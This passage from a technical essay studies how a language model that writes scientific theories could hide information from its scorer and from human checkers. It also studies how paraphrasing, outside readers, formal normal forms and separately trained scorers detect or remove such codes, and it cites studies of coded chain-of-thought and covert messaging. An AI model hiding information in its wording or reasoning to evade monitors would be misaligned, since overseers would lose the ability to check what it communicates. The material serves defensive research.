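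More recent work has focused on measuring leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't directly affect a model's performance, and that even accurate concepts can leak. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated how much more the estimated concepts revealed about the label than the true ones did. The score was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a design that represents each concept with a list of numbers. The scores come from a single training run, but they fit the view in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that such richer representations tend to amplify leakage. Another design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't show that the prediction depends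 on the explanation.

### How far this applies to text

Rounding each estimate to yes or no removes the extra digits that carried the leak. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data where the concepts contained no information about the label. Models that passed on the full estimates were still highly accurate, but accuracy fell to about 50%, the level expected from guessing, when the estimates were rounded.

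Although text is made of discrete words, it is closer to the unrounded estimates than to the rounded concepts, because a sentence can be worded in several ways without changing its meaning. A yes-or-no concept leaves no such choice. The eight wordings of the red-light theory can carry three bits without changing what the theory means, just as the decimals of an estimate can carry information without changing whether it rounds to yes. A constant such as 1.30117 can also carry information in its decimals, as can the blends of words in a continuous relaxation.

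Even yes-or-no concepts can leak information if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues made concepts by randomly splitting the space of possible images in two and recording which side each image fell on. A network distinguished odd digits from even ones with 55.8% accuracy using one such concept, 78.3% using a hundred, and 92.4% using unrounded estimates of the same hundred. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that irrelevant yes-or-no concepts can leak information. A theory padded with true remarks about the greenhouse could leak information the same way if the scorer had learned what the remarks correlated with.

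### A reader trained on random selections

In independent concept models, the first network learns only from human labels, so these models don't show what happens when the writer learns from the reader's scores. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied that situation with explainers that select a few pixels of an image. A second network then predicts the label from those pixels.

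L2X, an existing method, jointly trains a selector network that chooses which pixels to show and a second network that predicts the label from them. On handwritten digits, the second network named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time from only one of the 784 pixels. The selector had recognised the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the image fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as labels, joint training with a penalty on the number of pixels shown favours solutions that show at most one pixel.

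Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains the second network on random selections, in which each pixel has a 50% chance of appearing. The selector still learns from this network's scores, but its choices are never used to train the network. They also trained a separate evaluator on random selections to test the explanations. BASE-X in the table is REAL-X with joint training restored, so it gives the fairest comparison.

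| Method | Second network's training | Accuracy with its own second network | Accuracy with the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | Joint | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | Joint | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | Joint | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | Random selections | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits to choose from, 11.4% is close to guessing. Two radiologists also ranked the methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08, and BASE-X was next at 2.29.

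Training the second network on random selections removes the reward for a code. Suppose the images are ones and sevens in equal numbers, and all four corners are always white. In joint training, the selector can show the top left corner for every seven and the top right corner for every one. The second network learns this rule and predicts the digit with certainty, so the log-likelihood is zero. A network trained on random selections was shown the top left corner with ones as often as with sevens, so it gives each digit a probability of one half. The log-likelihood is then −1 bit, the same as if the selector had shown nothing. The selector can raise the score only by showing pixels that differ between ones and sevens.

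The counterpart for theories is a scorer whose training data contain no link between wording and results once the meaning is fixed. If *I(D; T | m(T)) = 0* in those data and the scorer learns from them perfectly, then

$$s(D \mid T) = P(D \mid m(T))$$

and every wording of a theory gets the same score. Journal articles don't quite meet this condition, because their authors choose their words after seeing the results. Developers could instead have someone who hasn't seen the results write several versions of each theory, then pick one by lot.

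Finding data to go with the theories is harder. Jethani and colleagues could pair any random selection of pixels with the correct digit, because every image had a label. A theory needs data from a world in which it is true, and no one knows which theories are true of real greenhouses. Developers could simulate a greenhouse in which red light adds 30% to a seedling's height, then train the scorer on the simulated heights and a randomly worded description of the theory. But this covers only theories that someone can turn into a simulation.

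The sampler can also learn to exploit the mistakes of a separately trained scorer. REAL-X lost seven points when Jethani and colleagues replaced its second network with the evaluator, although both had been trained on random selections. Part of the drop probably comes from the selector fitting the errors of the network it was trained with. Random selections also contain about 392 pixels and almost never fewer than 340, so neither network was trained much on the sparse selections that the penalty encourages.

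In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia and colleagues attacked this kind of evaluator. They took a classifier's verdict on each film review and, using only that verdict and word frequencies, picked the ten words in the review most typical of it. From these words, the evaluator still labelled the reviews correctly 83.7% of the time. It had already learned which words went with good reviews, so no private convention was necessary. A theory sampler could similarly choose true statements that a separate scorer happens to associate with tall plants.

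### Replacing the reader

A weaker measure is to let the scorer learn from the sampler but replace the scorer regularly. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) does something similar for networks that converse in English. It starts from a seed model trained on human text, then alternates between optimising a model for the task and training a student to imitate it. If a new student doesn't pick up a convention from its teacher's examples, the convention disappears. The paper reports that this preserved sentence structure and solved the task better than standard methods.

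However, it doesn't fully preserve human language. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) found that models trained this way came to assign lower probability to human text than models trained with the main alternative, which mixes training on the task with training on human text. That alternative tended to collapse late in training, and Lu and colleagues combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

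If the sampler already has a code when developers reset the theory scorer, the order of the next steps matters. If the new scorer trains on the sampler's current theories first, it will learn the code again. If the sampler adapts first, the new scorer gives both wordings the same score, so the sampler's best response is to use them equally. In the earlier example with β = 0.5, one full round in this order erases the code. A new tilt of 51% would grow to only 58% in the next three rounds, so resetting the scorer every three rounds would keep such a code weak. But each reset also discards whatever the scorer has legitimately learned from the theories.

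### Scoring with several readers

Developers could instead score each theory with several readers from different model families. If one of four readers has learned a code worth six bits and the code doesn't affect the other three, how much it raises a theory's combined score depends on how the developers combine the scores.

| How the scores combine | Gain from the code |
|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 4.1 bits |
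| Average of the log-likelihoods | 1.5 bits |
| Lowest of the four | 0 bits |

Averaging the probabilities gives little protection because one very high value dominates the average. With averaged log-likelihoods, a six-bit code gains 1.5 bits and adds 6β bits to the penalty, so it raises the net score only if β is below 0.25. Taking the lowest score removes the gain, but then a single reader that misinterprets a good theory can give it a low score.

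These figures assume that the other three readers are unaffected by the code. If all four keep learning from the sampler's theories, all four can learn the code. Readers with separate weights may also share weaknesses. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of an evaluator from different random starting points and used a majority vote among them to choose a single word from each review. A fifth copy, left out of the vote, then labelled the reviews correctly 84% of the time. Readers from different families should have less in common, though some of the garbled prompts that Melamed and colleagues found with Vicuna also worked on Gemini and GPT-4.

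An outside reader can also be used only for testing. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024) describes a system that could be tested this way. A language model reads a question and writes out its reasoning, then must answer from the reasoning alone. Training raised its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 19.6% to 57.1%. Corrupting the reasoning lowered the probability of the correct answer more than it did in comparable models that still had access to the question.

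The corruption test shows that the model depends on its own text, which is the second part of the definition of a hidden encoding. It doesn't show that the model uses the text's ordinary meaning, since corruption would also destroy a code. The paper argues that a KL penalty and the usual tendencies of gradient training discourage codes. Developers could test this by giving the same reasoning to a model from another family, again without the question, and measuring the steganographic gap. For theories, they could repeat the measurement at intervals during training. A growing gap would be a warning sign, though it may also mean that the scorer is getting better at horticulture.

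### What a separate scorer gets wrong

A scorer that has never seen a sampler's theories may judge them badly. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) identifies the same problem in independently trained concept models, where the second network learns from correct concepts but must then use noisy estimates. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that independent training performs worse with yes-or-no concepts and attributes this to the lack of communication between the two networks.

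Havasi and colleagues' results suggest that better design can recover most of the accuracy lost by training separately. Their plain independent model was ten points behind the best joint model at naming birds. The gap was only one point when they used yes-or-no concepts and a first network that accounted for how concepts are correlated. Their yes-or-no models also had a more powerful second network, so the concepts don't explain all of the improvement. On hospital records, the improved model slightly outperformed every joint model.

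But in both of those data sets, the concepts contained everything relevant to the label. When Havasi and colleagues removed some of the concepts, the yes-or-no model again performed worse than the joint model. They closed the gap by adding a side channel, a set of extra yes-or-no values whose meanings the model learned in training, and suggested that people might be able to interpret some of them. Scientific theories are more like this incomplete case, because they always leave something out.

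A misjudgement can also change which theory scores higher. Suppose the sampler writes an unfamiliar theory about the share of red in the total light, which predicts 90% of seedlings correctly. The scorer interprets it poorly and gives each of its predictions a probability of only 60%. A familiar theory predicts 80% correctly, and the scorer gives each of its predictions the appropriate 80%. Over ten trays of twelve seedlings, the familiar theory gets a likelihood about 450 times higher on average, even though it predicts less accurately.

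Unlike a frozen scorer, a separately trained one can eventually recover from this. Horticulturists could test the unfamiliar theory and publish their results, and the scorer could then learn from their articles. This would be slow, and it would be safe only if the horticulturists described the theory in their own words. If they copied the sampler's phrasing, any code in it would enter the scorer's training data.

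## Can tests of equal meaning detect or remove hidden encodings?

A score that depends only on a theory's overt meaning shouldn't change when someone rewords the theory. Developers can therefore test a trained sampler by rewording its theories and checking whether their scores fall. They can also reword theories during training, so that the scorer never receives the sampler's own words. Both methods work much better against codes in the choice of words than against codes in the choice of what to state.

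### Measuring the paraphrase gap

A rewriter is a person or language model that takes a theory *T* and writes new versions *T′* with the same overt meaning. The paraphrase gap is the average fall in the theory's log-likelihood:

$$g(T, D) = \log s(D \mid T) - \mathbb{E}_{T'} \log s(D \mid T')$$

A gap between the scorer's results on original and reworded theories is only weak evidence of a hidden encoding, because machine rewording can make any text clumsier and harder for a scorer to use. A tester should therefore put human-written theories through the same rewriter and compare the two gaps.

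Suppose the sampler and a group of horticulturists each write theories for 100 trays, and the rewriter makes five versions of every theory.

| Author of the theories | Average gap | Standard deviation between theories | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler | 1.4 bits | 2.6 bits | 0.26 bits |
| Horticulturists | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits | 0.15 bits |

The sampler's excess is 0.9 bits, with a standard error of √(0.26² + 0.15²), or 0.30 bits. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.3 to 1.5 bits and excludes zero. With only 20 theories from each source, the interval would be 0.9 ± 1.3 bits and include zero. Making 50 versions of each theory instead of five wouldn't narrow the interval much if most of the variation is between theories. To detect an excess of 0.1 bits, the tester would need about 3,600 theories from each source.

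Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, tried a similar measure on models deliberately taught a code. The models solved three kinds of puzzle by reasoning in writing, and the code replaced numbers and key terms in that reasoning with fixed substitutes. GPT-4o-mini then reworded the reasoning, and Liu and colleagues measured how much less probable the model's answer became. On all three kinds of puzzle, the measure distinguished the models that had learned the code from the original model. On one kind, though, the signal was clearest early in training and faded later, so a single test at the end could miss a code. Liu and colleagues also warn that the original model might not be a healthy baseline. Using theories written by people as the baseline would avoid that problem.

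Their measure divides the change in log-probability by the sum of the two log-probabilities (with the sign reversed), which keeps it between −1 and 1. This is convenient for comparing puzzles but less suitable for theories. A six-bit code about one tray would score −0.44 if the notebook covered only that tray, but −0.03 if it covered ten similar trays. In both cases the six bits would favour the theory over its rivals by a factor of 64, so a gap in bits is more informative.

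### Gaps without a code, and codes without a gap

The 0.9-bit excess in the example could arise without a code if the rewriter removes meaningful detail. Suppose 15 of the sampler's 100 theories end with "except for numbers 3, 8 and 11, where it is the other way round," and the rewriter shortens this to "with a few exceptions." Each of those theories loses six bits of log-likelihood, which is 0.9 bits when averaged over all 100. Comparing them with the horticulturists' theories doesn't correct for this if the horticulturists' theories contain no such lists.

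Rewriters do lose content. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) had GPT-5.1 compare reworded reasoning with the original on 100 examples from each of three subjects. It judged 98% of the science examples equivalent, 93% of the mathematics and 92% of the logic. If 8% of rewordings each lost six bits, the average gap would be about half a bit. The summaries and coherence edits that damaged natural language autoencoders are a real case of this problem.

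If the rewriter lost exceptions, 15 scores would fall sharply and the other 85 would fall by an ordinary amount, whereas removing a code from every theory would lower most of the scores sharply. But losing a rarely used code could look like losing content, so the tester would still need to read the theories whose scores fell most. She could also show both versions to an outside reader. If the reader's predictions worsen as much as the scorer's, the rewriter has probably removed something the theory stated openly.

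A rewriter can also hide a gap in the scorer's performance by making the theory easier to use. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) audited 400 machine paraphrases of test questions. Only 13 contained different numbers from the original, and those expressed equivalent quantities, such as "10 years" for "a decade." But the paper warns that a paraphrase can do part of the reasoning, for example by turning "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" into "the remaining 3." With such help, a scorer might do as well with the reworded theory as it had with the code.

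Style can also cause false alarms. If the scorer gives higher likelihoods after formal prose, the sampler will learn to write formally, and a casual paraphrase will lower every score even though the formality carries no information about any particular tray. The horticulturists never learned to write for this scorer, so their theories won't show the same fall. Swapping the wordings of two trays whose theories have the same overt meaning distinguishes style from a code, because the swap preserves the benefit of formal prose but gives the scorer the wrong hidden message for each tray.

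### Rewording inside the training loop

To remove codes instead of just detecting them, developers can put the rewriter between the two networks. The scorer then reads only reworded theories, and the sampler's reward for a theory is the logarithm of its average likelihood over rewordings:

$$S(T, D) = \log \mathbb{E}_{T' \sim R(T' \mid T)}\big[s(D \mid T')\big]$$

Here *R(T′ | T)* is the probability that the rewriter turns *T* into *T′*. Suppose that this depends only on the overt meaning of *T*, as if the rewriter had listed the theory's claims, thrown the text away and written the claims out afresh. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing a message can't add information about its source. Applied to texts with the same overt meaning, it gives

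$$I(D; T' \mid m(T)) \le I(T; T' \mid m(T)) = 0$$

So the scorer receives no information about the data beyond the overt meaning, however long it trains with the sampler. This guarantee is attractive because the scorer can keep learning from new theories, unlike a frozen scorer.

Real rewriters keep some of the original wording. The inequality still applies, so the scorer can't receive more hidden information than the rewording preserves about the original wording.

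The 55% tilt from the earlier example shows how much preservation is too much. Suppose the rewriter leaves the wording unchanged with probability *r*, and otherwise picks one of the two wordings at random. At *r* = 0.9, the scorer sees the first wording in 54.5% of the theories about tall leftovers and learns that association. When the sampler next uses the first wording, the rewriter delivers it intact 95% of the time, so the average likelihood of a tall leftover is 0.95 × 0.545 + 0.05 × 0.455, or 0.5405. The rewriter has weakened the tilt twice, once while the scorer was learning and once while it was scoring. In general,

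$$\frac{p_{n+1}}{1-p_{n+1}} = \left(\frac{\tfrac{1}{2} + r^2\,(p_n - \tfrac{1}{2})}{\tfrac{1}{2} - r^2\,(p_n - \tfrac{1}{2})}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

and a small tilt grows only if *r²* is greater than β. At β = 0.5, it develops as follows.

| Wording left unchanged | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 55% | 59.9% | 69.1% | 83.3% | 96.1% | 99.8% |
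| 90% of the time | 55% | 58.0% | 62.8% | 69.9% | 79.2% | 88.7% |
| 50% of the time | 55% | 52.5% | 51.2% | 50.6% | 50.3% | 50.2% |

A fairly poor rewriter is therefore enough to stop this code. At β = 0.5, it can leave the wording unchanged up to 71% of the time and still stop the code. The maximum falls to 41% for the limited scorer that treats three linked leftovers as independent.

But writing a theory involves many more choices than one between two wordings, and a rewriter doesn't disturb them all equally. It might replace nearly every noun but keep the claims in their original order. Training would then suppress a code in the nouns and strengthen one in the order of claims. Safety depends on the feature that the rewriter preserves best, and developers may not know in advance which feature that is. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of language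 models could still learn to communicate covertly when a third model reworded every message from the start.

How developers average the scores across rewordings matters, as it does with several readers. If a six-bit code survives one rewording in ten, it gains 2.9 bits when developers average the likelihoods, but only 0.6 bits when they average the log-likelihoods. Averaging the likelihoods makes more sense in Bayesian terms, but averaging the log-likelihoods is safer when the rewriter is imperfect. It also takes little compute, because a single rewording per theory at each training step gives an unbiased estimate.

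Natural language autoencoders would be a good place to try this. Developers could pass each description through a rewriter from an unrelated model family before the reconstructor receives it, and switch between several rewriters so that the pair couldn't rely on the quirks of any one. The extra computation should be modest compared with training two language models by reinforcement learning. The drawback is that rewording would stop being a useful test. If the pair learned to hide information in the meaning of the descriptions, every rewriter would preserve it, and the paraphrase gap, the researchers' main warning sign, would stay small.

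Rewording can also make useful text less useful. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) considers the same remedy for models that reason in writing, and notes that rewording can moderately reduce performance if the model hasn't been trained to handle it. It also recommends sometimes reading the original as well, since the rewriter may have removed something true that the model wrote down but didn't need for its reasoning. For theories, a person should at least read the reworded text, because the score is based on it.

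### How much information survives rewording?

Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning*, made an early attempt to measure this. They first showed that a model could benefit from a code. They trained GPT-3.5 to begin its answers to political questions with one of 18 stock introductions, each standing for an election year that helped reveal the user's politics. The model then agreed with the user about 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it answered directly. Introductions chosen at random didn't help, so the benefit came from the code, not the extra words.

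Roger and Greenblatt then tested rewording as a defence. An encoder answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer, GPT-3.5 reworded the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the bits. They wrote the encoders and decoders themselves, using language models as components, because they wanted codes at least as good as any that models of the time might learn. The questions were 256 open-ended instructions and 254 mathematics problems.

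Several schemes could hide multiple bits in an answer without noticeably reducing its quality. Rewording the answers almost always cut the hidden information to less than two bits per answer, or about three bits per thousand characters. Rewording barely affected the quality of the mathematical answers, but it lowered a judge model's preference for the answers to open-ended instructions by 8%.

At three bits per thousand characters, "Red light makes seedlings taller" could carry only a tenth of a bit, and identifying three exceptions among twelve seedlings would take more than 2,500 characters. But this rate is an average based on how often a whole message arrived without error. For 30-bit messages, an average of two bits per message means that about one in fifteen did. Those rare successes would greatly raise a score based on average likelihood.

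The order of training also favoured the defence. Roger and Greenblatt assume that developers train the rewriter after the encoding model's weights are fixed, so they ignored tricks that a better-trained rewriter would stop. When a rewriter is part of training, the sampler adapts to the rewriter instead. The three-bit figure is therefore weak evidence of how much information a sampler could learn to get past a fixed rewriter over thousands of updates.

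They also point out that a rewriter must be too weak to recognise and preserve the code, yet good enough to understand the text. They used GPT-3.5 to reword GPT-4's text. This could be difficult with theories, since a weak model might not understand "shade debt" well enough to express it in other words.

Some choices in a text are hard to change by rewording, even for a rewriter that understands them. Roger and Greenblatt mention the choice of an example to illustrate a general idea and of a large prime number in cryptography. In other cases, the rewriter may not understand the text well enough, such as when it can't tell whether two function calls in a program can be swapped. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that a message carried by the way a model reasons survives rewording better than one carried by particular words.

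A faithful rewriter is also likely to keep the remark that the greenhouse door is green in some form, and one instructed to preserve every number will keep all the digits of 1.30117. Roger and Greenblatt tried a second rewriter that was given the question and kept only information relevant to answering it. For theories, such a rewriter could drop the colour of the door and round the constant. It might also drop the fact that the door stood open on a frosty night, if it failed to identify the frost as relevant.

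### Theories in logic or code

Formal languages make it much easier to remove choices of wording. "Every seedling under red light is tall" becomes

$$\forall x\,\big(\mathrm{Red}(x) \rightarrow \mathrm{Tall}(x)\big)$$

and someone could equally write that every seedling that isn't tall isn't under red light. A program can convert both to the same normal form, a standard way of writing a formula. It can also sort the parts of a theory and rename its variables in order. Five conditions joined by "and" can come in 120 orders, which is room for nearly seven bits, and sorting removes all of it. Neutral renaming does the same for predicates, which are terms such as Red(x) that are true or false of an object. If every theory calls its first predicate P1, with a definition from a fixed glossary, the sampler can't signal anything by choosing between Seedling(x) and Sprout(x).

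A normal form of this sort meets the condition for the data-processing argument exactly for the choices it covers, but it can't cover them all. The formula above is written in first-order logic, which can express statements about all objects and the relations between them. Results that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing published in 1936 imply that no program can decide whether any two first-order theories are equivalent. A program that converted all equivalent theories to the same normal form would make this decidable by comparing the texts, so no such program exists. Equivalence is decidable in more restricted languages, such as those with only one-place predicates like Tall(x), although checking it can be very slow. It may not be decidable for theories that compare seedlings with a two-place predicate such as TallerThan(x, y).

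A more serious problem is that logic doesn't determine what its predicates refer to. Suppose a theory includes the rule that heavy seeds produce tall seedlings, and a neural scorer judges from photographs whether Heavy(x) is true of each seed. If the scorer has learned to treat seeds in the back row as heavy, Heavy(x) will keep that hidden meaning in every normal form of the theory.

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in systems where a neural network recognises concepts in an image and a logical rule turns them into a decision. They call it a reasoning shortcut when the network reaches the best possible training score with concepts that don't have their intended meanings. In their example, a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights makes the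 right decision every time. If developers reuse it in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and run them over.

They also show how to count these shortcuts in an idealised setting. The number of ways to assign concepts that fit the training data perfectly is

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\Big\{\textstyle\bigwedge_{g}\ \beta_K(\alpha(g)) = \beta_K(g)\Big\}$$

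where *g* is a true situation that occurs in training, *α(g)* is what the network reports, and *β_K* is the decision that the rule draws from it. The car has four possible situations, since there may or may not be a red light and there may or may not be a pedestrian. The network must report the empty road with a green light correctly, because that is the only case in which the car goes. It can report each of the other three as any of the three, so 27 assignments fit the data and only one is right.

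Adding tasks that use the same concepts reduces the number of possible assignments. If the network must also drive the ambulance correctly, it can no longer confuse a red light with a pedestrian, and only four assignments remain. The three wrong ones all confuse a pedestrian at a red light with a pedestrian at a green one. The equivalent for theories would be to use Heavy(x) in many theories about different outcomes, such as germination in addition to height. Marconato and colleagues also consider labelling some of the concepts directly, which would mean weighing some seeds. They found no remedy that works widely, and were particularly doubtful about those that need no labels.

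Checking for shortcuts in advance is also hard. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a set of rules is free of them is coNP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases. The paper traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, just as a symmetry in the training objective allows "red" and "white" to swap meanings. Predicate names can add to the difficulty because, as *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) notes, people are likely to make assumptions about what learned concepts mean.

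If a formal theory is written as a program, a neural scorer that reads it as text can respond to its comments, variable names and layout. These don't affect the result if an ordinary computer runs the program to calculate the probabilities. Two programs that calculate the same probabilities then get the same likelihood, even if nobody can prove them equivalent, so execution avoids the problem of normal forms. The extra digits in 1.30117 would affect the predictions only by slightly changing the number. A program could still extract exceptions from those digits, but it would have to contain the instructions for doing so. A reader could find those instructions, and their length would count in the prior.

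A theory that a computer executes must state everything its predictions depend on. "Red light makes seedlings taller" would need an exact probability, along with rules for watering and soil if those matter. Execution also fixes only the logic, not the meaning of the concepts it uses. In the systems that Marconato and colleagues studied, a neural network supplies those concepts, and the shortcuts arise there. Heavy(x) is safe from drift if it means that a scale reads more than 20 milligrams, but its meaning can drift if a jointly trained network determines when it applies.

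### Comparing predictions instead of wordings

Another test gives the same theory to a different reader. A horticulturist who took no part in the training gets the theory and the scorer's notes on lamps and positions, but not the heights. She estimates the probability that each seedling is tall, and the tester compares her estimates with the scorer's. This is one way to measure the steganographic gap, and it also shows the tester which plants the two readers disagree about. If they agree on nine seedlings but the scorer confidently predicts the opposite for numbers 3, 8 and 11, the tester knows which of the scorer's predictions the theory fails to explain to a person.

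The test can catch a complete swap of meanings, which faithful rewording cannot. Suppose white light works better in a tray and nine of the twelve seedlings follow that pattern, but the networks have learned to use "red" to mean white. The theory reads "Red light makes seedlings taller." The scorer gives each of the nine an 80% chance of turning out as it did, while the horticulturist gives each 20%, and these chances are reversed for the other three. Her log-likelihood for the tray is therefore 12 bits lower than the scorer's, although the paraphrase gap is zero.

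| Case | Rewording | Comparison with an outside reader |
|---|---|---|
| "Young plants" marks a tall leftover | Score falls | Scorer predicts better |
| Digits of 1.30117 mark exceptions | No fall if the rewriter keeps numbers | Scorer predicts better |
| Greenhouse door marks an exception | No fall if the rewriter keeps every fact | Scorer predicts better |
| "Red" and "white" have swapped meanings | No fall | Opposite predictions |
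| No code, but the rewriter drops an exception | Score falls | Similar predictions |
| No code, but the scorer knows more horticulture | No fall | Scorer predicts better |

The last case is the main source of false alarms. The steganographic gap corrects for it by subtracting what each reader can predict without the theory. This correction is imperfect because a plainly written theory may also improve a scorer's predictions more if the scorer has more background knowledge.

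Human estimates are noisy, so the test needs many trays. If the difference between the two readers' log-likelihoods has a standard deviation of three bits across trays, the tester needs about 36 trays before an average gap of one bit reaches two standard errors. That requires 432 estimates, or 864 counting the predictions made without a theory. An independent language model could then replace the horticulturist for the thousands of other theories, provided that its predictions had matched the horticulturist's on those 36 trays.
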